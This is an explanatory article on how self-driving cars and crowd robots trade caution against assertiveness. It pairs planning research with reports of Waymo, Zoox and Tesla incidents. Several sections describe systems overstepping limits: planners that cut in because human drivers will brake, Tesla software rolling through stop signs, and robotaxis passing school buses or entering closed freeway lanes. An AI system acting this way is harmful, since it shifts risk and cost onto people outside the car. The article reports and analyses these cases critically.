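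Trautman tested this with a robot over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours. At densities near one person per square metre, his best planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. An otherwise advanced planner that did not account for people's cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to whatever was nearby failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

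This is good evidence that expecting cooperation can make a robot both safer and less timid, because the tests involved real people on their way to lunch. The result doesn't transfer directly to cars, because overhead cameras tracked the people, and a small indoor robot bumping into someone is much less serious than a car pulling out in front of a van.

Engineers can also let software learn to cooperate through practice. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that turns laser measurements directly into a velocity. They report that it beat earlier methods in simulation and in the real world. But it is hard to tell what such a policy has learned, and Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation* that learned policies may still treat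 people merely as moving obstacles. They also warn that simulated crowds behave differently from real ones.

### One doorway, three planners

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) note in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that robots start to perform badly long before they freeze. In one earlier experiment, performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, below the level at which robots froze. A car creeping across a junction has the same problem even when hardly anyone is around.

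They trace both creeping and pushing in to pacing mismatch, their term for misjudging how willing people are to make room. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is wide enough for both.

Suppose, for illustration, that the door is 2 metres wide, each of them is 0.6 metres wide, and they need 0.3 metres between them. Their centres must then be at least 0.9 metres apart, and neither centre can be more than 0.7 metres from the middle of the door. They would both like to go through the middle.

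The first planner predicts the pedestrian's path separately, without considering the robot:

**person's path = the path the person likes best**

**robot's path = the path the robot likes best that is safe, given the person's path**

The forecast puts the pedestrian in the middle of the door. Even if the robot squeezes against the frame, their centres are only 0.7 metres apart, so the robot has to wait or dodge. But the pedestrian would probably move over a little. If each moved 0.45 metres to the side, both would fit.

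The second planner chooses both trajectories together. It looks for the pair that gives the two the most of what they want while keeping them far enough apart:

**choose both paths to maximise (robot's liking + person's liking), with enough distance between them**

In principle this planner can find the solution in which both move over. But it requires a measure of how strongly each of them prefers one path to another, which it takes in the open room and holds constant. A person may not mind drifting a metre to the side in an empty room but has much less freedom in a doorway. In the simulated case, the planner predicted that the pedestrian would slow down before the door and then dart through the gap, and it planned a similarly aggressive move for the robot.

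The second planner expected cooperation but still mispredicted the encounter. A robot that acts on such an implausible prediction can startle the person it should accommodate.

The third planner predicts how the preferences themselves will change. It represents each walker's preference at each moment as a bell curve over positions. The peak is where the walker would most like to be, and the width is the walker's flexibility, or willingness to be somewhere else. The planner adjusts both curves together, keeping them close to what they were at the start while limiting how much they overlap:

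**overlap = ∫ P_robot(x) × P_person(x) dx**

The overlap shrinks if the peaks move apart or the curves get narrower. A narrower curve means that a walker has settled on a side and will stick to it. In the example above, if the peaks are 0.9 metres apart and each curve has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the overlap is 0.25. If both standard deviations fall to 0.2 metres, the overlap is 0.009, about 28 times smaller, although nobody has moved any further to the side.

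With this planner, both walkers adjusted their flexibility near the door and passed through together. They also started changing course further from the door than with the other planners and made fewer unnecessary movements. Adjusting early helps predictability because it gives the other person more time to respond.

Sun, Trautman and Murphey call this an "anecdotal case study". It used one simulated doorway and a pedestrian whose behaviour came from a model. It shows that the first two assumptions can produce bad plans, but not how often they do so with real people, or whether the third planner predicts real people correctly.

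Bell curves are also a poor fit for some choices. A pedestrian who would happily pass on the left or the right, but not straight ahead, has a preference with two peaks. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Move Beyond Trajectories*, had already built a planner that allows for this. It starts with many possible paths for each walker and repeatedly updates their probabilities:

**new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−expected collision penalty)**

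Suppose passing on the left and passing on the right are equally likely at first, with expected penalties of 2 for the left and 0.5 for the right. After one update, the probability of passing on the right rises to about 82%. The other walkers' probabilities change too, so the planner recalculates the penalties and repeats the process. In tests with recorded pedestrians and in simulation, the planner's safety and efficiency were close to those of people. But recorded pedestrians can't react to the robot, so the recordings are a limited test of negotiation.

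### Planning through the other driver's response

Traffic is less crowded than a cafeteria, but a wrong guess is more dangerous and drivers often want different things. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had a car account for the other driver's reaction when planning its own actions. They started from the premise that cars that only predict and avoid other drivers are defensive and hard to interpret.

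The method puts one optimisation inside another. First the researchers estimate what a human driver is trying to achieve, such as keeping up speed, staying in lane and avoiding collisions. They do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the weights that make recorded driving look close to optimal. For any plan that the car might follow, the software can then work out the driver's best response:

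**response(plan) = the human action that scores highest for the human, given the car's plan**

The car chooses its own plan with that response filled in:

**chosen plan = the plan that scores highest for the car, given response(plan)**

Suppose a car is deciding whether to merge ahead of another driver, with invented scores for each outcome. If the car cuts in, the driver behind can brake, which scores −2 for her, or keep going and crash, which scores −100, so she will brake. The car gets 5 points for merging ahead of a driver who brakes and 0 for waiting, so it cuts in.

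A planner that expected her to keep going would have predicted a crash and waited. Accounting for her response stops the car from waiting unnecessarily, but this works only because she doesn't want to crash. Making her more cautious, say by changing the −100 to −1,000, wouldn't protect her, because she would still brake. The car's score doesn't include the 2 points she loses, so the car will take advantage of any driver who reliably avoids collisions, as nearly all drivers do.

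The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to get her to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. Nobody programmed these specific manoeuvres. The same method can produce polite or obnoxious driving, depending on the car's objective.

The researchers also tried it with ten licensed drivers in a simulator. They compared a car that planned only to drive well with one that had an extra reward for a particular effect on the driver. People slowed down, moved aside or went first significantly more when the car planned for that effect, though they did not behave exactly as the model predicted. This shows that a car can influence drivers in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody and the participants had little time to learn the car's habits.

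The method also gives the car an unrealistic advantage. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the arrangement as a leader–follower game, in which the car leads and the person responds. The model assumes that the person can work out the car's plan for the next moment and won't try to influence the car in return. That may be reasonable for a second or two, but not when two drivers are each edging forward to see who will give way.

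A Nash equilibrium gives neither side the lead. It is a set of plans in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. But a planner that calculates one exact path for each person still relies on people following those paths, which *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation* considers too assertive. Its planner uses probabilities instead, so it can account for a person who will usually, but not always, give way. The researchers ran it on a four-legged robot among real people to demonstrate that it is practical with only the robot's own sensors and computer.

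A car can also test its guess about a driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that chose actions to reveal a person's driving style or attention. It began to inch forward at intersections to see whether it could go. The paper found that this worked much better than passively watching the driver.

Human drivers also inch forward to gather information, and this makes sense when the car can still stop. But to the other driver, a car doing this looks the same as one that is about to pull out, so she may brake unnecessarily. The car's objective may not account for this effect.

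### Charging the car for inconvenience

If the car ignores the inconvenience it causes other people, the natural fix is to include that inconvenience in its objective. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) did this in response to planners like the one above, which they say cut people off or inch forward to go first. They expect the choice of objective to matter more as planning improves, since a better optimiser will be more effective at achieving a selfish objective.

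Their courtesy cost is a precise version of the "effect on others" term in the general driving objective:

**total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, person's cost with this plan − person's cost in the alternative)**

The weight λ sets how much the person's inconvenience counts. The second part measures how much worse off she is than in some alternative situation. It is zero if she is better off, so the car gets no bonus for doing her favours.

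Suppose a driver's cost is 2 if nobody disturbs her and 9 if the car cuts in, so the inconvenience is 7. The car's own cost is 3 for cutting in and 8 for waiting. With λ at 0, the car ignores her inconvenience and cuts in. With λ at 1, cutting in costs 3 + 7 = 10, so it waits. The car switches to waiting once λ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues worry that a car that simply added up everyone's costs would be penalized for costs it didn't cause, which could make it too conservative. For example, a driver stuck behind a bus has a high cost whatever the car does. Comparing her situation with an alternative isolates the part of her cost that the car is responsible for.

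The choice of alternative turns out to matter a lot. They consider three:

- The car isn't there at all.
- The car is there, but does whatever is best for the person.
- The car carries on doing what it was doing.

Which alternative is used to define courtesy can change who goes first. For example, a driver may be about to turn right while the autonomous car approaches from her left. Under the first two alternatives, she could have turned straight away, so making her wait is an inconvenience, and a courteous car slows down to let her in. Under the third, she would have had to slow down for the car anyway, so the car can keep its speed and go first without inconveniencing her further.

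On an ordinary road, the third one fits best with right of way. A driver on the main road who stops to let someone out may be kind, but she surprises the people behind her. A car that considers only the person in front of it ignores the people behind. Sun, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied courtesy towards one driver at a time, and that it is hard to be courteous to everyone.

One of their simulations produced an odd result. An obstacle blocked the car's lane, so it had to pass through the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. With a high enough λ, the car backed up to stop the vehicle behind it from getting in her way. Its objective included courtesy only to her, so it ignored the effect on the vehicle behind. They acknowledge that this may not be practical on real roads.

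In more ordinary simulations, the car behaved sensibly. As λ rose, it left a larger gap when it merged in front of someone, and in some cases it merged behind them instead. When turning left, the selfish car went immediately and made an oncoming driver brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection until the driver had passed.

But a large λ can make the car timid again. In heavy traffic, almost every merge makes somebody slow down a little. If λ is 20 and merging costs the driver behind 0.5 points, the car will accept up to 10 points of delay rather than merge. If merging would cost the next driver the same, and the car plans only a few seconds ahead, it will wait for her too.

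λ can be estimated from the way people drive. Sun, Zhan and colleagues took 153 recorded lane changes from a California freeway and used 100 of them to fit the weights of two objectives, one with a courtesy term and one without. They then tried to reproduce the other 53 with each objective. The one with the courtesy term produced lane changes that were significantly closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the car behind.

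This suggests that drivers consider the people they merge in front of to some extent, but it doesn't prove that they do so out of courtesy. A driver who leaves a large gap may just be afraid that the car behind will hit her, and the model without courtesy had only a simple measure of distance to represent that fear. Sun, Zhan and colleagues also note that a model learned from human driving may not be what a car should optimise.

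### Estimating how selfish a driver is

Courtesy governs how the car treats other drivers, but it also needs to predict how they will treat it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how someone weighs their own reward against another person's, as an angle θ:

**utility = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other's reward**

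At 0° a driver cares only about her own reward. At 45° she gives her own and the other person's equal weight, which psychologists call prosocial. At 90° she cares only about the other person's. Negative angles describe competitive drivers, who gain from the other person's loss.

Suppose an autonomous car has to merge ahead of a human driver. If she slows down to let it in, she loses 2 points and the car loses nothing. If she keeps her speed, she loses nothing and the car loses 6 points, because it has to stop at the end of its lane.

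| Driver's angle | Utility of letting the car in | Utility of keeping her speed | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 1 × (−2) + 0 × 0 = −2 | 1 × 0 + 0 × (−6) = 0 | keeps her speed |
| 45° (prosocial) | 0.71 × (−2) + 0.71 × 0 = −1.4 | 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × (−6) = −4.2 | lets it in |

Her choice changes where tan θ = 2/6, at about 18°. A little concern for others is enough to make drivers let someone in when doing so inconveniences them little and the other driver needs it badly.

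The car estimates each driver's angle from how they move. The software predicts what the driver would do at each of several possible angles, compares these predictions with what she has done so far, and uses the best-fitting angle for its next prediction. The car then calculates a Nash equilibrium in which it and the drivers around it all pursue their own utilities, and carries out its part.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. The baseline method assumed that other drivers would stay in their lanes and not react.

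| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.00 |
| Interaction, all drivers selfish | 0.95 |
| Interaction, best constant angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| Interaction, angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

Allowing drivers to interact helped only a little when the model assumed that they were all selfish. Most of the improvement came from letting them weigh each other's rewards. The 25% reduction is in squared error. The typical error in distance fell by about 13%, since the square root of 0.753 is about 0.87. That is useful, but a 2-metre error would still be about 1.7 metres, so the car would need a margin for the remaining error.

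The angle also changes during a merge. In one recorded example, a driver at first left no room for a merging car, then dropped back to let it in, then closed the gap behind it. The model assigned the driver a selfish angle, then a more prosocial one, then a selfish one again. The driver's character is unlikely to have changed twice in a few seconds, so the angle probably describes what a driver is doing at the moment. That makes it useful for short-term predictions but much less useful for judging what sort of driver someone is.

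A car can learn little about a driver who has no reason to react to it. In a simulated merge, the car's estimate of the other driver was poor at first, became accurate when the two cars started to affect each other, and grew less accurate again afterwards. The estimate is therefore least reliable before the car begins to move over, when it would be most helpful.

The recordings support the predictions, but Schwarting and colleagues tested the car's own decisions only in simulation. In their left-turn example, two selfish drivers pass without slowing, a third, altruistic driver slows down, and the car turns in front of her. This shows how the method works when drivers fit the model, but not how it would cope with drivers who don't.

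Someone also has to choose the car's own angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that it could be prosocial, become more competitive during merges, or be a setting for the user. With a user setting, the passenger would save time while other people had to brake.

### A game of chicken at the crossing

A considerate car has a weakness of its own, which is that people may learn to take advantage of it. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to analyse how pedestrians would behave around autonomous vehicles. The game is chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the car would each like to go first:

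| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | both lose time | pedestrian loses time |
| **Pedestrian crosses** | car loses time | collision |

Pedestrians usually yield in this game today, even where they have priority. Millard-Ball explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that they have far more to lose in a collision and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. A pedestrian who thinks only of herself makes the same comparison as a car turning left, and crosses only if the chance of a collision times its harm is less than the inconvenience of waiting.

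Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 point by waiting and 100,000 points in a collision. She should cross only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. If one driver in a thousand isn't looking, she should wait. But if she trusts an autonomous vehicle to stop in all but one case in ten million, she can step out every time.

The pedestrian can step out because the car will brake, just as the car in the earlier merge could cut in because the driver would brake. But a car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 21 metres to stop, so stepping out closer than that is dangerous even if the software always tries to yield.

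The car can't safely make this pedestrian wait by sometimes refusing to yield. It would have to hit at least one in every 100,000 people who stepped out, so a fleet that met a million such people a day would hit at least ten of them daily. The car can instead lose less time when it yields by setting off promptly once the crossing is clear. Autoware stands still for several seconds after that, which adds delay without protecting anyone who has already crossed.

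Millard-Ball expects traffic in dense city centres to be slow as a result, and cyclists to ride in front of cars more confidently. Planners could respond by putting up fences and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or by giving the streets over to pedestrians. He also suggests that autonomous vehicles might cut in front of one another, since the other vehicle would reliably brake.

This argument is based on incentives, not measurements of what pedestrians do, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect would be so strong. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that pedestrians may be unable to tell autonomous vehicles from ordinary cars while both are on the road, and so keep waiting. That doubt is weaker for driverless taxis, because people can often see that the driver's seat is empty.

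Another reason is that most people aren't purely selfish. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies in which about half of people were prosocial and about 40% considered only their own reward. A prosocial pedestrian might wait for a car full of passengers even if she knew it would stop. But the selfish 40% could be enough to hold up traffic. If someone reaches a crossing every ten seconds, a selfish person arrives every 25 seconds on average. It is also unclear whether people would extend the kindness they show each other in such studies to an empty taxi.

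The simulator study by Sadigh and colleagues offers some indirect support for Millard-Ball's prediction because it shows that drivers adapt to a car's behavior. But he predicts habits that people would form over months of meeting cars that always stop, which a single session can't test. Similarly, a model of how drivers respond to a merging car, learned from recordings of people driving among people, may become inaccurate once drivers discover that the autonomous car gives up whenever they close the gap.

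## What has happened on public roads when cars were too cautious or too bold?

Most of the trouble with overcautious robotaxis has come from cars stopping where other drivers don't expect them. In October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car wasn't qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, on a stretch with no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

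Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews this crash and 77 others from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, all of which involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. Other drivers' mistakes explain most of them, and the Waymos' own mistakes were almost always excessive caution. The review relies on Waymo's reports to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the descriptions may favour the company.

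Some of these cars had reached the limit of what they could handle, and stopped to wait for help. In March 2026, a rider in Miami posted that roadworks had led their Waymo to the edge of its service area, where it slammed on the brakes and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. Several cars had to swerve, and the Waymo stayed there for 45 minutes before a tow truck removed it. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a Waymo that was doing 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph. It stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted the car, but the foot wasn't broken.

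One reason to make stopping the default after a crash is that moving can injure someone trapped under the car. In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. Understanding AI suspects that this led Waymo to make its own cars more reluctant to move after a crash, which is plausible. But staying put can also hurt someone, for example if a wheel has stopped on their foot, so a car needs to detect what is under its wheels rather than follow either rule every time.

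Too much caution on ordinary streets does less damage but affects more people. In the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) interviewed Jennifer Jeffries, a San Francisco resident who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos. She once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, and until recently she wouldn't take a Waymo downtown. Getting past a stopped vehicle can mean crossing a double yellow line, so a car with a huge penalty for breaking rules and a small one for holding people up would wait until the unloading was finished.

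Where a robotaxi stops also matters. At least one of the 78 crashes happened while a Waymo was stopped in a no-stopping zone. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether the stop was lawful, or whether a taxi would have stopped there. The second question is more relevant to the driver behind, who needs to anticipate the stop.

### Hard braking

Hard braking has injured some of the test drivers who sit in the cars before they go driverless. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025 at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The news site TechCrunch obtained the figures from the US workplace safety regulator. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. Another seemed to start backing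 up for no reason, and its steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

Braking hard for children may well have been the right decision, even if it hurt the driver's neck. Other cases are harder to defend. Zoox test drivers said that as of July 2026 their cars still braked too hard at almost any speed when the system wrongly detected something on the road. One said the whole system sometimes shut down, which also caused abrupt braking. Raising the weight on comfort would be a poor remedy for either problem because it would also soften emergency braking.

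Estrada (2026), in *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, notes that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, entered new cities and drove more test miles. Some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots. The injury count therefore doesn't show whether the cars are braking harder than they used to. A rate per mile would separate harder braking from more driving, but the injury reports don't include one.

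Sudden braking can also hurt the people behind. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation into Zoox after two motorcycles ran into the back of Zoox cars that had braked suddenly.

### Do other drivers hit autonomous vehicles from behind more often?

In 48 of the 78 serious Waymo crashes, or 62%, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those 48 happened while the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, so the high share of rear-end crashes is not strong evidence that Waymos brake when people don't expect it.

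| What the Waymo was doing | Hits from behind |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

A driver who runs into a car at a red light probably wasn't looking, and no driving style would have helped much. A surprising stop is more likely to have contributed to the crashes in the next two rows. In one of the six yielding cases, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot. The motorcyclist fell into the path of another car and died. Two other cases may have involved phantom braking, where a car brakes for something that isn't there. One Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. Another began to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights,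 and Waymo didn't explain why.

The 62% figure doesn't show whether Waymos are hit from behind more often than human drivers are. If a car almost never hits anything itself, most of its crashes will be other people's fault, and hits from behind will be a large share of a small total. A useful comparison would use rates per mile. Understanding AI doesn't give that rate for human drivers, but it can be roughly estimated.

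Waymo estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. So for every 100 injury crashes that human drivers have, Waymos would have about 18 over the same distance. If 62% of those are hits from behind:

**0.62 × 18 ≈ 11**

Other vehicles therefore hit Waymos from behind more often than they hit human drivers only if such hits make up less than about 11% of human drivers' injury crashes. Roughly three in ten police-reported US crashes are rear-end collisions, and about half of the vehicles in those are the ones in front. That puts the human share at around 15%, so a Waymo is probably no more likely than a human driver to be hit from behind.

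This estimate is crude because it combines Waymo's own benchmark with crashes from a slightly different period and applies a national average to cars that drive mostly on city streets. It also doesn't show whether smoother braking could have prevented some of the 19 hits on Waymos that were moving or yielding.

### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

By late 2025, Waymo had decided its cars were too passive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for Waymo to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that vehicles that are too passive become disruptive.

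He gave one example of what had changed. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. When a stopped delivery truck blocks the lane, a person would go around it, and Waymos now do too. In terms of the driving objective, the car accepts a penalty for breaking a rule so that it can make progress and stop holding up the people behind it. This assertive style is a deliberate choice, since the company describes the trade-off and defends it.

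Riders noticed the benefit. Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, or maybe better. But she also says they get closer to other cars than a person would, and she sometimes thinks, "Ooh that was really close."

People outside the cars were less pleased. Sophia Yen was driving through a two-lane tunnel behind two Waymos when both changed lanes at the same time, something she had never seen anyone do there. When Marc Schreiber crossed the street in front of a Waymo, it began to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. This surprised him, and he concluded that someone had made the programming more aggressive.

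Schreiber's complaint is the opposite of the problem with Autoware, which stays stopped after a pedestrian has finished crossing. A Waymo that sets off as soon as the pedestrian is out of its way avoids that delay but can frighten someone still within arm's reach. A pause of a second or so would presumably suit both the pedestrian and the driver behind.

The change also made the cars harder to predict for a while, even where the new behaviour was better. For years, drivers in San Francisco could count on a Waymo to let them go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time. A software update can change the behaviour of every car in the fleet within days, and the people around them find out only when a car does something new.

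The evidence is too thin to attribute every bold move after this to the new style. Bindley describes a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling, which has nothing to do with taking one's turn and makes a car harder to predict. A resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping, but Waymo says that its cars always aim for a complete stop.

The best-known case is from September 2025, when police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. They pulled the car over, and a Waymo employee apologised through a speaker. At the time, police in California couldn't ticket a car without a driver. Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific incidents. Nothing on record shows whether the car failed to detect the sign, had a wrong map or calculated that the turn was worth making, and each of these would need a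 different fix.

### Tesla's rolling stops and "Mad Max"

Tesla also chose bolder driving, but in a driver-assistance system. From October 2020, test versions of its Full Self-Driving software could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less. Many people do the same, but it is illegal. After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 and turned the feature off with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

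The cause in that case is certain because Tesla's engineers programmed the behaviour and the conditions for it. The company copied a habit that drivers expect from each other at a quiet junction, but the regulator refused to allow it in software.

In October 2025, Tesla added a speed profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its existing "Hurry" profile. The person in the driver's seat selects the profile, but the choice also affects other people on the road, who have no say in it.

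NHTSA was already examining about 2.9 million Teslas when the "Mad Max" profile came out. It had 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using the driver-assistance software, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some described cars running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. By early December 2025, the agency had counted about 80 violations. "Mad Max" can't have caused the violations in the first 58 reports, which predate it. When a car enters an oncoming lane, the software is more likely to have misidentified the lane than to have accepted a known risk, though a report alone can't prove that.

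These numbers are also hard to compare with Waymo's because they don't include the number of miles driven and cover only the mistakes that the supervising driver failed to prevent. Supervisors can also make mistakes of their own. In Atlanta in January 2026, a safety driver for the robotaxi company May Mobility fell asleep with his hand resting on the steering wheel. This kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

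Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service in Austin. It reported two injury crashes there in July 2025 and none between August 2025 and mid-March 2026. But Tesla redacts its crash descriptions, so Understanding AI could say little about the crashes.

### School buses: courtesy based on a wrong prediction

In the autumn of 2025, Waymos drove past stopped school buses. US drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Although the incidents looked like the clearest case of excessive assertiveness, Waymo gives a different explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice it filed for the resulting recall.

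Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

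The car broke the law because it followed a sensible rule about not impeding buses but wrongly predicted what the bus would do. When a bus has its stop arm out, other vehicles are supposed to stay where they are. To a parent watching from the pavement, the robotaxi would have looked impatient. Giving more weight to not impeding the bus would have made the problem worse.

Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and Waymo reported no collisions. By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a school bus took priority over keeping out of the way.

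The repair may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the repair had worked. Reuters reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA also has to find the causes of the later incidents, which may differ from the one Waymo described in 2025.

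### Closed freeway lanes: a failure to understand the scene

Freeway construction zones caused Waymo's most serious regulatory trouble of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymos pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
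| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three Waymos enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 10 November | A Waymo tries to pass police who are slowing freeway traffic |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
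| 17 November | Waymo has paused freeway driving across the country |
| 20 November | Waymo announces two recalls |

In May, a Waymo passenger posted that his car "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. He said he "felt utterly helpless" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

Waymo explained the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. It said that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zones, or both. If a car hasn't recognised that cones mark a closed lane, its planner will use the lane to keep clear of a truck. If the car has recognised the closure but enters the lane because it treats the truck as the greater danger, the planner's weights are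 wrong. The report doesn't divide the 13 incidents between the two explanations, neither of which involves a decision to drive more assertively.

The June update addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help. But its cars entered closed lanes another 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. People outside the company can't tell whether the update reduced the rate of these entries without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

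The California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving after deciding that the company hadn't done enough to correct it. The department called the driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active work zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

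The freeway recall covers the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways as a temporary remedy while it worked on a permanent one. Waymo had handled flooding similarly. According to its flood recall report to NHTSA, in April, while it developed a final remedy, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Such restrictions are effective, but they don't improve the cars' ability to recognise a flood or a closed lane.

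### Police directions: a missing social rule

The Waymo that tried to pass the police on 10 November had reached a traffic break. In a traffic break, California police drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while people clear debris or a crash ahead. The car went onto the shoulder to get past, and the police blocked it.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by a traffic break after moving to California. No sign or signal told him what to do, but he slowed down and stayed behind because an officer swerving with the lights on obviously wanted people to stay back. A Waymo can detect the police car and the free shoulder and still lack the rule that nobody overtakes police who are using their cars to hold back traffic. Waymo hasn't published a detailed cause for this incident, so the missing rule is an inference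 from what the car did.

The second recall of 20 November, which followed a collision, concerned intersections where an officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the Waymo followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to Rivers, Waymos failed to stay stopped for hand signals. A human driver who has been told to wait keeps waiting when a passing bus blocks their view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

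Rules of this kind are hard to list in advance. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. He expects companies to solve such problems as they come up, "recall by recall". That may work for rare and harmless surprises, but it is less reassuring when the car unexpectedly meets a road crew on foot.

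### Waymo's crash record

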